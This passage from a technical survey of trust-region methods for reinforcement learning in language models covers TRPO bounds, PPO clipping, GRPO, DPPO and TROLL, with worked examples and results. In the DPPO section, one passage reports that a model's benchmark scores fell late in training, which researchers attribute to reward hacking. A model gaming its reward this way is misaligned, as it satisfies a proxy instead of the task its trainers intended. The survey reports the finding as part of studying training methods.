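where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value and r̄ is now the discounted total reward. Kakade and Langford had a similar bound, but only for policies that follow the old policy most of the time and another policy occasionally. The 2015 result covers any pair of policies, including two versions of a neural network. Because α² never exceeds the largest KL divergence in any state, the bound remains valid with that KL in its place.

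Maximising the right-hand side guarantees that the true reward doesn't fall. At the old policy, L and the penalty are both zero, so the right-hand side equals the old mean reward. Its maximum is at least that high, and the new policy's true reward is at least as high as the maximum. Repeating the procedure therefore never lowers the true reward, provided the advantages are exact.

The penalty in this guarantee is large, though. With γ = 0.99, which Schulman and colleagues used in their experiments, it is about 39,600 × A_max per nat of KL. At a KL of 0.01, the penalty is 396 × A_max, while the identity implies that no policy can gain more than 100 × A_max. A sharper constant and Pinsker's inequality reduce the penalty to 99 × A_max, which is still almost as large as that limit.

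### From the penalty to an average KL limit

Schulman and colleagues say that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, and that a smaller penalty is hard to choose reliably. TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate under a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence.

The theory calls for a limit on the largest KL in any state, which would mean a separate constraint for every state. TRPO limits the average over states that the old policy visits:

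$$\max_\pi\ L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\delta$$

Limiting the average change in the policy instead of the maximum gives up the guarantee. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) proves that limiting the average, however tightly, does not limit the maximum. If the policy changes by 1 nat in a context that arises once in 10,000 answers, the average for the whole answer rises by only 0.0001 nats. The only experimental check covers only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, which was the only one simple enough for a limit on the maximum. Schulman and colleagues found that the version with this limit learned somewhat more slowly than the version that limits the average, but behaved similarly.

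### One update, step by step

1. The old policy generates a batch of samples, which provide estimates of the advantages. The simpler version of TRPO adds up the rewards that followed each action. A second version, called "vine", returns the simulator to selected states and tries several actions from each, which gives less noisy estimates but needs many more simulator runs.
2. Backpropagation computes the gradient g of the surrogate with respect to the network's parameters.
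3. The algorithm looks for the direction that raises the surrogate fastest for a given amount of KL. For a small parameter change d, the average KL is about ½dᵀFd, where F, the Fisher information matrix, contains the second derivatives of the KL. The best direction is then s = F⁻¹g, the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step measures distance in the parameters instead, although equal parameter changes can affect the policy very differently.
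4. The algorithm multiplies s by √(2δ/sᵀFs), the step length at which the approximate KL equals δ.
5. A line search computes the actual surrogate and the actual KL for the proposed policy, and shortens the step until the surrogate has improved and the KL is within δ. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined performance.

The third step uses F, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a network with 33,500 parameters, the size used in TRPO's game experiments, that is more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing them by solving Fs = g through repeated multiplication of F by a vector. Automatic differentiation can compute each product with about as much computation as one gradient. Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations sufficient. They also estimated F from a tenth of the batch,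 so the ten products together took about as much computation as one gradient on the full batch.

In the running example with δ = 0.05, suppose the policy has one adjustable score per output, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The natural gradient then changes the scores in proportion to the rewards, so the step is an exponential tilt of the old policy. The scaling formula gives a temperature of 2.12. The tilt at that temperature has a true KL of 0.055, which exceeds δ because the quadratic approximation slightly underestimates the KL, so the line search shortens the step. The table assumes it halves the step.

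| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL(old ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Full natural-gradient step | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.055 |
| After one halving | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.013 |
| Exact solution for δ = 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.050 |
| MPO's target with the same limit | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.046 |

The exact TRPO solution differs from MPO's target because TRPO limits the forward KL, KL(old ‖ new), while MPO's E-step limits the reverse KL, KL(new ‖ old). Forward KL weights each output's log-ratio by its old probability, so C's weight stays at 0.1 however much its probability rises, and TRPO gives C slightly more probability than MPO does. With a limit of 2.31 nats, MPO's target could consist of C alone, but TRPO's solution would always include A and B, because forward KL is infinite when one of the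 old policy's outputs has zero probability under the new policy.

The exact solution is proportional to π_old/(Λ − r), with Λ ≈ 3.28. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same form for a forward KL penalty. The difference between the methods vanishes for small steps, because both directions of KL have the same quadratic approximation. MPO's M-step also limits KL in TRPO's direction.

### Results on simulated robots and games

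Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, with networks of 364 to 8,206 parameters and δ = 0.01 throughout. Both versions of TRPO solved every task, with results averaged over five runs. The older natural gradient method uses the same update direction but a fixed step size. Even with the best step size from a search, it did well only on the two easier tasks and found no hopping or walking gait that moved forward. Controlling the KL of each step therefore made a large difference on the harder tasks.

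The simpler version of TRPO scored slightly higher than deep Q-learning, a leading method at the time, on four of seven Atari games. It did far worse on some others, such as Breakout, where it scored 10.8 points against 168. Each game took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. Schulman and colleagues ran each version only once per game, although they say scores vary substantially between runs. The results show that one method with fixed settings could learn very different tasks from images, but they are weak evidence for ranking TRPO against other methods.

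### The cost for a large language model

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note that TRPO's second-order calculations are difficult to scale. Conjugate gradient typically stores four vectors, each with one entry per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these take up 128 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Each line-search trial also requires running the batch through the model again.

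Measuring the KL also adds computation, since an exact value for one token requires both policies' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Qwen3 models, which compute 151,936 values per token. For a batch of 512 answers with 4,000 tokens each, the old policy's values alone would be about 311 billion numbers. Becker and colleagues found that five to ten tokens usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, so an approximation can ignore the rest. PPO, the usual choice for language models, instead clips the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for the sampled token, which requires neither full distributions nor second derivatives.

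### Bounds for text generation

Language-model training usually gives one reward at the end of an answer and doesn't discount it. With γ = 1, the classical penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derive two bounds for answers of at most T tokens, with rewards between −r_max and r_max:

$$\bar r(\pi)-\bar r(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\ \ge\ L(\pi)-2\,r_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

$$\bar r(\pi)-\bar r(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\ \ge\ L(\pi)-4\,r_{\max}\,D$$

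Here α is again the largest total variation in any state, and D is the expected sum of the total variations over an answer's tokens. The first bound comes from the same argument as the classical one. A change at token t affects every later token, and adding up these effects gives the factor T(T − 1). The second bound uses the fact that total variation can't exceed 1, which limits the effect on the rest of the answer no matter how many tokens remain.

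The first bound works well for very short answers. In the example with two minus signs, the penalty is 4α². Maximising the bound raises the probability of each sign from 0.1 to 0.3 and guarantees a mean reward of at least 0.34. The actual mean reward is 0.42. Two more updates raise it to 0.48 and then 0.495, close to 0.5, the maximum for a model that chooses the signs independently and gives both the same probability.

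For an answer of 1,000 tokens, with a total variation of only 0.001 at every token and rewards between 0 and 1, the first penalty is about 2 and the second is 4. No policy can gain more than 1, and the gain predicted by the surrogate is also at most 1, because each token adds at most 0.001. Neither bound can therefore show that such an update is an improvement. Shifting the rewards to run from −0.5 to 0.5 halves both penalties without changing the task, but the predicted gain still can't exceed either penalty by a useful margin.

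If two policies have a total variation distance of 0.001 at each token and sample with the same random numbers, their outputs would differ at about one token in a 1,000-token answer. The first bound is therefore informative only when both policies would usually produce the same answer word for word.

The second bound can't guarantee an improvement for an answer of any length, because its right-hand side is never positive. Each token's total variation can add at most 2r_max times its size to the surrogate, and the bound subtracts 4r_max times its size. Qi and colleagues describe this bound as the tighter one for long answers, which is true once the total variation exceeds about 0.002 per token. Both bounds are still useful for deciding what an algorithm should limit, such as the change in each token's distribution.

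### Tighter bounds for long answers

Li and colleagues reduce the error bound's dependence on length from T² to T^1.5. The classical argument adds up total variation token by token, so the estimated chance that the two policies have diverged grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Li and colleagues instead add up KL and convert the sum to total variation with Pinsker's inequality, so the estimate grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the KL at every token is at most κ, where κ is no more than 2/T, the error is at most (4/3)T^1.5 κ. Another of their bounds grows only in proportion to T, but it also depends on the KL between the distributions of whole answers.

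In the 1,000-token test, the new penalty can be as low as about 0.08 instead of 2, which is small enough to certify some updates. This requires the KL to be 0.000002 nats per token, the lowest possible for a total variation of 0.001. The KL can be much higher for the same total variation. If each change halves the probability of a token that started at 0.002, the KL is nearly 200 times the minimum, and even the best of the new bounds gives a penalty above 1.

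Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first informative ones for long answers, but in their own numerical example the penalty still exceeds the maximum reward of 1, which makes the guarantee uninformative. With 4,096 tokens and a KL of 0.0001 at each, the classical penalty is 1,677. Their best bounds reduce it to 8.2, or to 4.1 with additional assumptions about total variation. For the T^1.5 bound to fall below 1 at this length, the KL at every token would have to be under about 0.000003 nats. In one of their experiments, they set the limit at 0.05 nats, more than 10,000 times higher.

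The method enforces the limit by excluding any answer in which some token exceeds it, but this doesn't by itself guarantee the bound. Li and colleagues explain that the bound holds only if every context the model could reach meets the limit, in which case no answers would be excluded. If some answers do exceed the limit, the bound no longer applies, so the share of excluded answers is useful mainly as a warning sign.

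A large model can exceed the limit before any training step. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model round numbers differently, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities. In models that send each token through only some of their parts, a tiny difference can change which parts are used. In an example from Li and colleagues, this alone lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

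Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the T² dependence but use the bound to decide where an answer can change safely. A change at token t can affect the T − t tokens after it, so early changes contribute more to the possible error. Their method therefore allows less change at the start of an answer than at the end. It also limits the average change over every prefix of the answer, so large early changes reduce how much later tokens can change.

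With the settings Mao and colleagues used for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, these rules make the worst-case penalty eight times smaller than a uniform limit would. For an answer of 8,000 tokens, the penalty is still about 360,000, which is too large for the bound to give a useful guarantee. The rules still helped in practice. On three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's best average score was 31.9%, compared with 28.2% under a uniform limit. The model did worse when the same per-token limits were assigned to random positions instead of in order, which supports the bound's implication that early changes matter more.

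## From ratio clipping to direct divergence limits in language models

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and four co-authors introduced in 2017, replaces TRPO's limit on KL divergence with a rule that uses only each sampled token's probability ratio ρ, new policy over old. The surrogate objective already uses ρ, so the rule adds almost no computation. But it is a much weaker limit than TRPO's, and several recent methods try to limit divergence directly while keeping the computation manageable for large language models.

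### The clipped objective, case by case

For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where Â is the token's estimated advantage and ε is usually 0.2. The clip function leaves ρ alone inside the range 0.8 to 1.2 and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range. Because PPO takes the smaller of the two terms, the effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

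| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the token's probability | Raises it | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers the token's probability | Lowers it |

In PPO, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. If its probability has fallen, PPO pushes it back up, however far it has fallen. In *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe this rule as a mask on the ordinary policy gradient that removes a token only if its ratio is outside the clipping range and the update would push the ratio further out.

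At the first gradient step on a batch, the old and new policies should be identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only when the trainer takes several steps on the same samples. Qi and colleagues took eight steps in most of their larger experiments.

### GRPO keeps the clipping and drops the critic

The critic that PPO uses to estimate advantages is expensive to train and often inaccurate. GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

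$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer i receives the same advantage. If two of eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Some versions skip the division by the standard deviation.

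GRPO's original objective also subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *F-GRPO* (2026) sets β to zero, and so does *HarnessSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases. In such runs, clipping is the only explicit limit on how far the policy moves.

### Why clipping does not create a trust region

In the running example, outputs A, B and C have old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and advantages of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With ε = 0.2, the clipped objective stops improving once A falls to 0.48, B rises to 0.36 and C rises to 0.12. A policy with probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 attains the maximum value of 0.12. A policy with probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64 attains the same value, although its forward KL from the old policy is infinite. Clipping removes the incentive to move further from the old policy but does not penalize doing so.

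The policy can still drift past the clipping range. A single gradient step can overshoot it, and because all tokens share the network's parameters, updates for other tokens keep changing the probability of a token whose own gradient is zero. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which clipping failed to bound the KL divergence. It also cites Engstrom and colleagues' finding that PPO's implementation details mattered more than clipping itself. The paper proposes replacing clipping with a quadratic penalty, whose gradient doesn't vanish when the ratio is far from 1.

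PPO also measures the change poorly. The total variation between two policies in a given state is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}},\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\,|\rho(y)-1|$$

PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the sampled token, so it effectively estimates an average from one sample. Suppose the new policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a total variation of 0.1. The single-sample estimate is 0.08 if the sample is A, 0 if it is B and 0.5 if it is C. PPO would stop raising C's probability if it sampled C but would not clip the update if it sampled A or B, although the policy has changed by the same amount in each case.

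### Rare and common tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that this error is systematic in language models, whose vocabularies contain many very improbable tokens. They give two examples:

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Within 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Yes |

PPO blocks further increases in the rare token's probability, even though less than 1% of the total probability has moved. It lets the common token's probability keep falling after a change 19 times as large. If clipping held exactly and each batch raised the rare token's probability by the full 20%, going from 0.0001 to 0.01 would take 26 batches.

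To see which tokens clipping affects, Qi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words that structure an argument, such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". They also included some ordinary function words and punctuation.

A second experiment removed the clipping limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. With both limits removed, the reward of Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose considerably faster and training stayed stable. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's outputs varied but did little for learning speed. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but the reward later fell as the outputs lost variety. These results are good evidence that clipping slows learning by restricting low-probability tokens, at least for this small model.

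### DAPO, CISPO and GSPO

Several methods from 2025 changed the clipping rule without measuring divergence. DAPO raises the upper limit but not the lower one, commonly using a range of 0.8 to 1.28. This change, called Clip-Higher, is meant to let the probabilities of rare tokens grow. The rare token's probability in the example could then rise from 0.0001 to 0.000128 in one batch, instead of to 0.00012, but would still need 19 batches to reach 0.01. *HarnessSQL* explains that DAPO also discards groups in which all answers have the same reward, and averages the loss over all tokens in the batch instead of giving every answer equal weight.

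CISPO keeps a gradient for every token. It multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by the advantage and by the ratio, with a cap on the ratio:

$$\min(\rho,\,c)\;\hat A\;\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

In CISPO, the trainer treats the capped ratio as a constant, so the cap limits the size of a token's contribution without removing it. The model therefore keeps learning from rare but useful tokens. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargaining agents, uses a cap of c = 5. The drawback is that CISPO has no trust region, so it keeps raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage however far that probability has already moved.

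GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

It then clips once per answer, so an answer contributes all its tokens or none. Averaging over many tokens reduces noise, so the limits have to be tight. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) gives the usual settings as 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. These limits allow the total probability of a 1,000-token answer to fall by 26% or rise by 49%.

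Averaging doesn't remove the bias against rare tokens, because GSPO still works with ratios. If only the rare token in a 1,000-token answer changes, from 0.0001 to 0.01, the mean ratio is 1.0046, which is over the upper limit, so GSPO would exclude the entire good answer. If only the common token changes, from 0.99 to 0.80, the mean ratio is 0.9998, which is within the limits.

### When sampling and training software disagree

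The analysis so far assumes that every ratio starts at 1, but in large systems the ratios often start at other values because the sampling and training programs give slightly different probabilities even with the same parameters. Qi and colleagues call this the training-inference mismatch. It is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Let μ be the sampling program's probability for a token, π_old the training program's probability with the same old parameters, and π its probability with the current parameters. The ratio then has two factors:

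$$\frac{\pi}{\mu}=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu}$$

The first factor comes from training and the second from the mismatch. If the sampler gives a rare token a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer gives it 0.00013, the ratio is 1.3 before any update. PPO would then discard the token from the first step if its advantage were positive. Qi and colleagues compared the sampler and trainer on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, and found that ratios varied widely for rare tokens while total variation stayed fairly stable.

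Much open-source training software avoids the second factor by clipping π/π_old, which requires an extra pass through the trainer with the old parameters. Qi and colleagues tested this choice on a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. MiniRL, a PPO variant that clips π/π_old, collapsed during training, as did CISPO and a policy gradient with no limit. A method that limited divergence from μ stayed stable and approached the maximum reward, but it collapsed when they measured divergence from π_old instead. Using μ also removes the extra pass, which saves about 25% of the training compute.

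They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. Blocking updates in below-average answers to tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, and these made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. With a threshold of 0.8, collapse still occurred. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so PPO would block it too if it measured the ratio against μ. These tests therefore support having a limit and measuring it against the sampler, but they don't show that a divergence limit is better than clipping.

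Engineers can also reduce the mismatch itself by using higher numerical precision or aligning the sampling and training programs more closely. For mixture-of-experts models, rollout router replay records which experts the sampler used for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones.

### DPPO masks updates by estimated divergence

Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps PPO's mask but changes the distance measure. It removes a token's gradient only when the divergence D between μ and π at that position exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1.

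Because an exact D would need the whole vocabulary, DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version distinguishes only between the sampled token and everything else. Its total variation is simply |μ − π| for the sampled token, and its KL divergence is

$$\mu\log\frac{\mu}{\pi}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\pi}$$

The top-K version tracks the 20 most probable tokens and the sampled one, and groups the rest as "other". vLLM, a widely used sampling program, returns no more than the top 20 for each position. In one training run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps.

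Merging tokens can lower the measured divergence but never raise it, so both approximations are lower bounds. The binary version can miss a large change. For example, if A falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and C rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the total variation is 0.3, but the binary estimate is zero whenever the sampled token is B, because B's probability hasn't changed.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) points out that limiting binary total variation is equivalent to clipping the ratio to between 1 − δ/μ and 1 + δ/μ. With δ = 0.2, the value in most of the larger experiments, a token at 0.0001 can rise to about 0.2. This setting also allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 0.19, and every other decrease that PPO allows, because 20% of a probability is never more than 0.2. Testing this version therefore measures the benefit of looser limits on rare tokens, but provides little evidence about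 tighter limits on common ones. The binary KL version, with δ = 0.05, blocks the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which has a binary KL of 0.18 nats, but still lets a token at 0.0001 rise to about 0.05.

These thresholds are practical settings and do not guarantee improvement. If the total variation were 0.2 at every position of a 16,384-token answer, the maximum length in most of the larger runs, the penalty in either of Qi and colleagues' bounds would be more than 13,000 times the largest possible reward. DPPO also enforces its limit as PPO does, by removing a token's gradient after the token has exceeded the limit, but updates for other tokens can still move that token further beyond it.

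Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in how DPPO decides whether an update points outward. The sampled token's ratio can move away from 1 while the divergence of the whole distribution falls. For a small step that raises sampled token k, the KL divergence from μ to π changes in proportion to

$$(\pi_k-\mu_k)+\sum_i\pi_i(\mu_i-\pi_i)$$

DPPO uses only the sign of the first term. Suppose μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and π gives them 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. Raising B moves its ratio further above 1, so DPPO would block the step if the divergence were over the threshold. But the formula gives 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045, so the step would bring the policy closer to μ, mainly by taking probability from C. The correction requires the top-K version because the binary version has too little information to show this difference. Zhou and colleagues report that the correction improved training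 across model sizes and precision settings.

### DPPO's results

Qi and colleagues ran five larger experiments on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with up to 16 sampled answers per prompt. Four used Qwen3-30B-A3B or its base version, with variations such as router replay and low-rank adapters, and one used Qwen3-8B-Base. The baselines were GRPO with Clip-Higher and CISPO, both anchored to the sampler. They measured performance by the average score over 32 attempts at each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

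In the reported training curves, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished higher in all five experiments. CISPO collapsed completely on the base mixture-of-experts model without router replay, and GRPO collapsed on Qwen3-30B-A3B. DPPO without router replay also outperformed both baselines with router replay. The top-K version did no better than the binary one. Results changed little as δ varied from 0.10 to 0.20 for total variation or from 0.05 to 0.15 for KL.

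In these runs, every method multiplied the gradient by a ratio capped at 5. DPPO's mask allows a rare token's probability to grow a thousandfold, but the cap prevents the token's gradient from growing with it. In the earlier stability test, a cap of 3 made training less stable, so the cap's effect probably depends on its size and on the mask.

A separate experiment used a learned reward. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on general instructions and evaluated it with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares replies with those of a fixed baseline:

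| Model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

These scores are from step 150, when the learned reward was 51.3 for DPPO and 36.7 for GRPO. By step 450, the rewards had risen to 70.3 and 45.2, but AlpacaEval scores had fallen, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. They therefore chose the earlier checkpoint, so the benchmark influenced the selection. The later decline shows that limiting each update does not prevent overoptimisation over a whole run.

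### TROLL projects each distribution back into a KL region

DPPO discards the gradient of a token that has moved too far. TROLL, from Becker and colleagues, keeps a gradient by replacing the model's distribution at that position with the closest one inside a KL limit. If π̃ is the network's current distribution and π_old the old one, TROLL solves

$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\le\varepsilon$$

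When π̃ is already within the limit, q = π̃ and nothing changes. Otherwise the solution is a weighted geometric average of the two distributions:

$$q\ \propto\ \tilde\pi^{\,1/(\eta+1)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\,\eta/(\eta+1)}$$

A larger η gives the old policy more weight. Like MPO's temperature, η comes from a dual problem with a single variable:

$$\max_{\eta\ge0}\ -\eta\varepsilon-(\eta+1)\log\sum_i\tilde\pi_i^{\,1/(\eta+1)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{old},i}^{\,\eta/(\eta+1)}$$

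A simple search finds η for many tokens in parallel. In the running example, suppose an update would move the policy to the β = 1 tilt, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Its KL from the old policy is 0.30 nats. TROLL's default limit is 0.05, which gives η ≈ 1.3 and a projected distribution of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. MPO has the same target for this limit, because the geometric average of the old policy and a tilt of it is a weaker tilt.

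**The gradient.** TROLL uses q in place of π̃ in the surrogate objective and sends gradients back through the projection. Changing the network's output changes q directly and also changes η. Let ℓ be the vector of the network's log-probabilities and u = 1 + log q − log π_old, the derivative of KL(q ‖ π_old) with respect to q. When the limit is active, the KL has to stay at ε, which determines how η responds:

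$$\frac{\partial\eta}{\partial\ell}=-\,\frac{u^{\top}\,\partial q/\partial\ell}{u^{\top}\,\partial q/\partial\eta}$$

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial\ell}=\frac{\mathrm{diag}(q)-qq^{\top}}{\eta+1},\qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial\eta}=\frac{\big(\mathrm{diag}(q)-qq^{\top}\big)\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}-\ell\big)}{(\eta+1)^2}$$

The full gradient combines the two effects by removing any change in q that would alter its KL from the old policy and keeping changes that move q along the boundary of the region. With two possible tokens, the boundary consists of isolated points, so this gradient is zero, as it is under clipping. With three or more tokens, the model can still learn how to distribute the allowed change among them.

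The projection keeps the projected distribution q inside the trust region, but the network's own output π̃ can remain outside it. TROLL therefore adds a penalty, KL(π̃ ‖ q), with q held constant, which pulls π̃ towards q but does not guarantee that π̃ enters the region.

TROLL uses a sparse approximation of the token distribution at each position. It keeps the most probable tokens until they cover 99.999% of the probability, up to a maximum of 64, and always includes the sampled token. It assigns every other token a probability of 10⁻¹². Becker and colleagues prove that if both distributions have the same top tokens with the same total probability, limiting the sparse KL to 0.05 nats keeps the true KL below about 0.051.

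In a test with 256 prompts and answers of at most 256 tokens, TROLL used about 6 gigabytes of extra memory across four GPUs, while just storing the full distributions would have required about 296. TROLL made each iteration 54% slower for a 0.6-billion-parameter model but only 9% slower for a 4-billion-parameter one, because the compute needed for projection doesn't grow with the size of the network.

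### TROLL's results

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and several older or smaller models. Their main mathematics dataset had about 17,000 problems, of which they held out 1,024 for testing. They also tested on seven other benchmarks. The table compares ordinary clipping at ε = 0.2 with TROLL for five ways of estimating advantages. Each cell lists the clipping result first. Dr.GRPO removes a bias in GRPO towards long answers, and REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over the whole batch.

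| Method | Qwen3-8B, held-out problems | Qwen3-8B, seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B, held-out problems | Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 → 69.1 | 54.1 → 55.1 | 32.3 → 38.9 | 31.3 → 35.0 |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3 → 67.4 | 54.9 → 54.6 | 33.1 → 38.9 | 31.7 → 35.9 |
| PPO | 60.2 → 71.5 | 50.8 → 59.1 | 32.4 → 35.3 | 31.9 → 34.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 → 72.8 | 52.0 → 57.8 | 32.3 → 38.0 | 31.1 → 34.4 |
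| GSPO | 0.0 → 70.6 | 0.0 → 58.0 | 9.3 → 39.0 | 12.7 → 33.3 |

Becker and colleagues summarise TROLL's gains in mathematics as roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. This fits most rows of the results table, but scores on some individual benchmarks fell. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, TROLL raised the 2024 AIME score from 43.9% to 54.7%, while the score on MATH, an easier benchmark, fell from 88.9% to 81.2%. OlympiadBench and Minerva scores also fell, by 5 and 4 points. Becker and colleagues report slight overfitting in the GRPO and Dr.GRPO runs on this model. The table doesn't show variation between runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

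The gains in code generation were larger. TROLL raised success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points across Qwen3 sizes (18% to 30% in relative terms) on about 25,000 programming problems, with the share of passed tests as the reward. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with TROLL did better than the 4-billion-parameter model trained with clipping. TROLL also kept the outputs more varied.

TROLL and clipping both restricted about 0.1% of tokens for most of training, so TROLL's advantage does not come simply from restricting more of them. TROLL also worked better with old samples. When the batch size increased from 256 to 2,048, which means more updates before each new set of samples, TROLL remained stable while clipping got steadily worse. Raising the KL limit from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered TROLL's scores, and reducing it to 0.01 only slowed learning.

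A better-tuned baseline might reduce the advantage, since the paper lists a single clip value of 0.2, without the higher upper limit that DAPO introduced to preserve variety. GSPO's usual limits are hundreds of times tighter than 0.2. If the GSPO runs used the listed value, clipping would almost never have taken effect, and their collapse would be weak evidence against GSPO.

Becker and colleagues tested TROLL only on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it is unknown how TROLL handles the larger mismatch in mixture-of-experts models. TROLL may also be harder to anchor to the sampler, because it keeps up to 64 tokens per position and vLLM returns 20. With vLLM, it would have to take the old distribution from the training program or use a coarser approximation. Anchoring to the training program led to collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

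### Comparisons from other groups

Independent replications of DPPO and TROLL are hard to find, and neither paper compares the two methods. Mao and colleagues compared their own method with GRPO, CISPO and DPPO, but Xiangxin Zhou was a lead author of both their paper and the DPPO paper. He was also a lead author of *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, which had two other DPPO authors as contributors.

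Other papers accept the criticism of ratio clipping without testing it independently. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) repeats the argument about rare and common tokens, and *BandPO* (2026) converts divergence limits into clipping ranges that depend on a token's probability. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also treats PPO's ratio as a noisy estimate of total variation, but it criticizes total variation itself because its resistance to policy change doesn't increase as the policy moves further away.

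*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) compares ratio-based methods on six mathematics benchmarks. The token-level version of its method scored 0.1 to 1.7 points higher than GRPO, whose scores varied by about a point. The sequence-level version beat one GSPO setting by 2.7 points on the 2024 AIME, but scored 1.9 points below another on AMC, an easier competition. Differences this small could change with the clipping thresholds or the choice of benchmark.

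## What training on rejected samples adds

PPO and GRPO raise the probability of good answers and lower that of below-average ones. RAFT and the original MPO don't directly lower the probability of bad answers, because RAFT discards every sample but the best and MPO gives bad samples a small positive weight. On hard prompts most samples are failures, and RAFT uses most of its computation to generate answers it then discards.

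### Raising a success and lowering a failure

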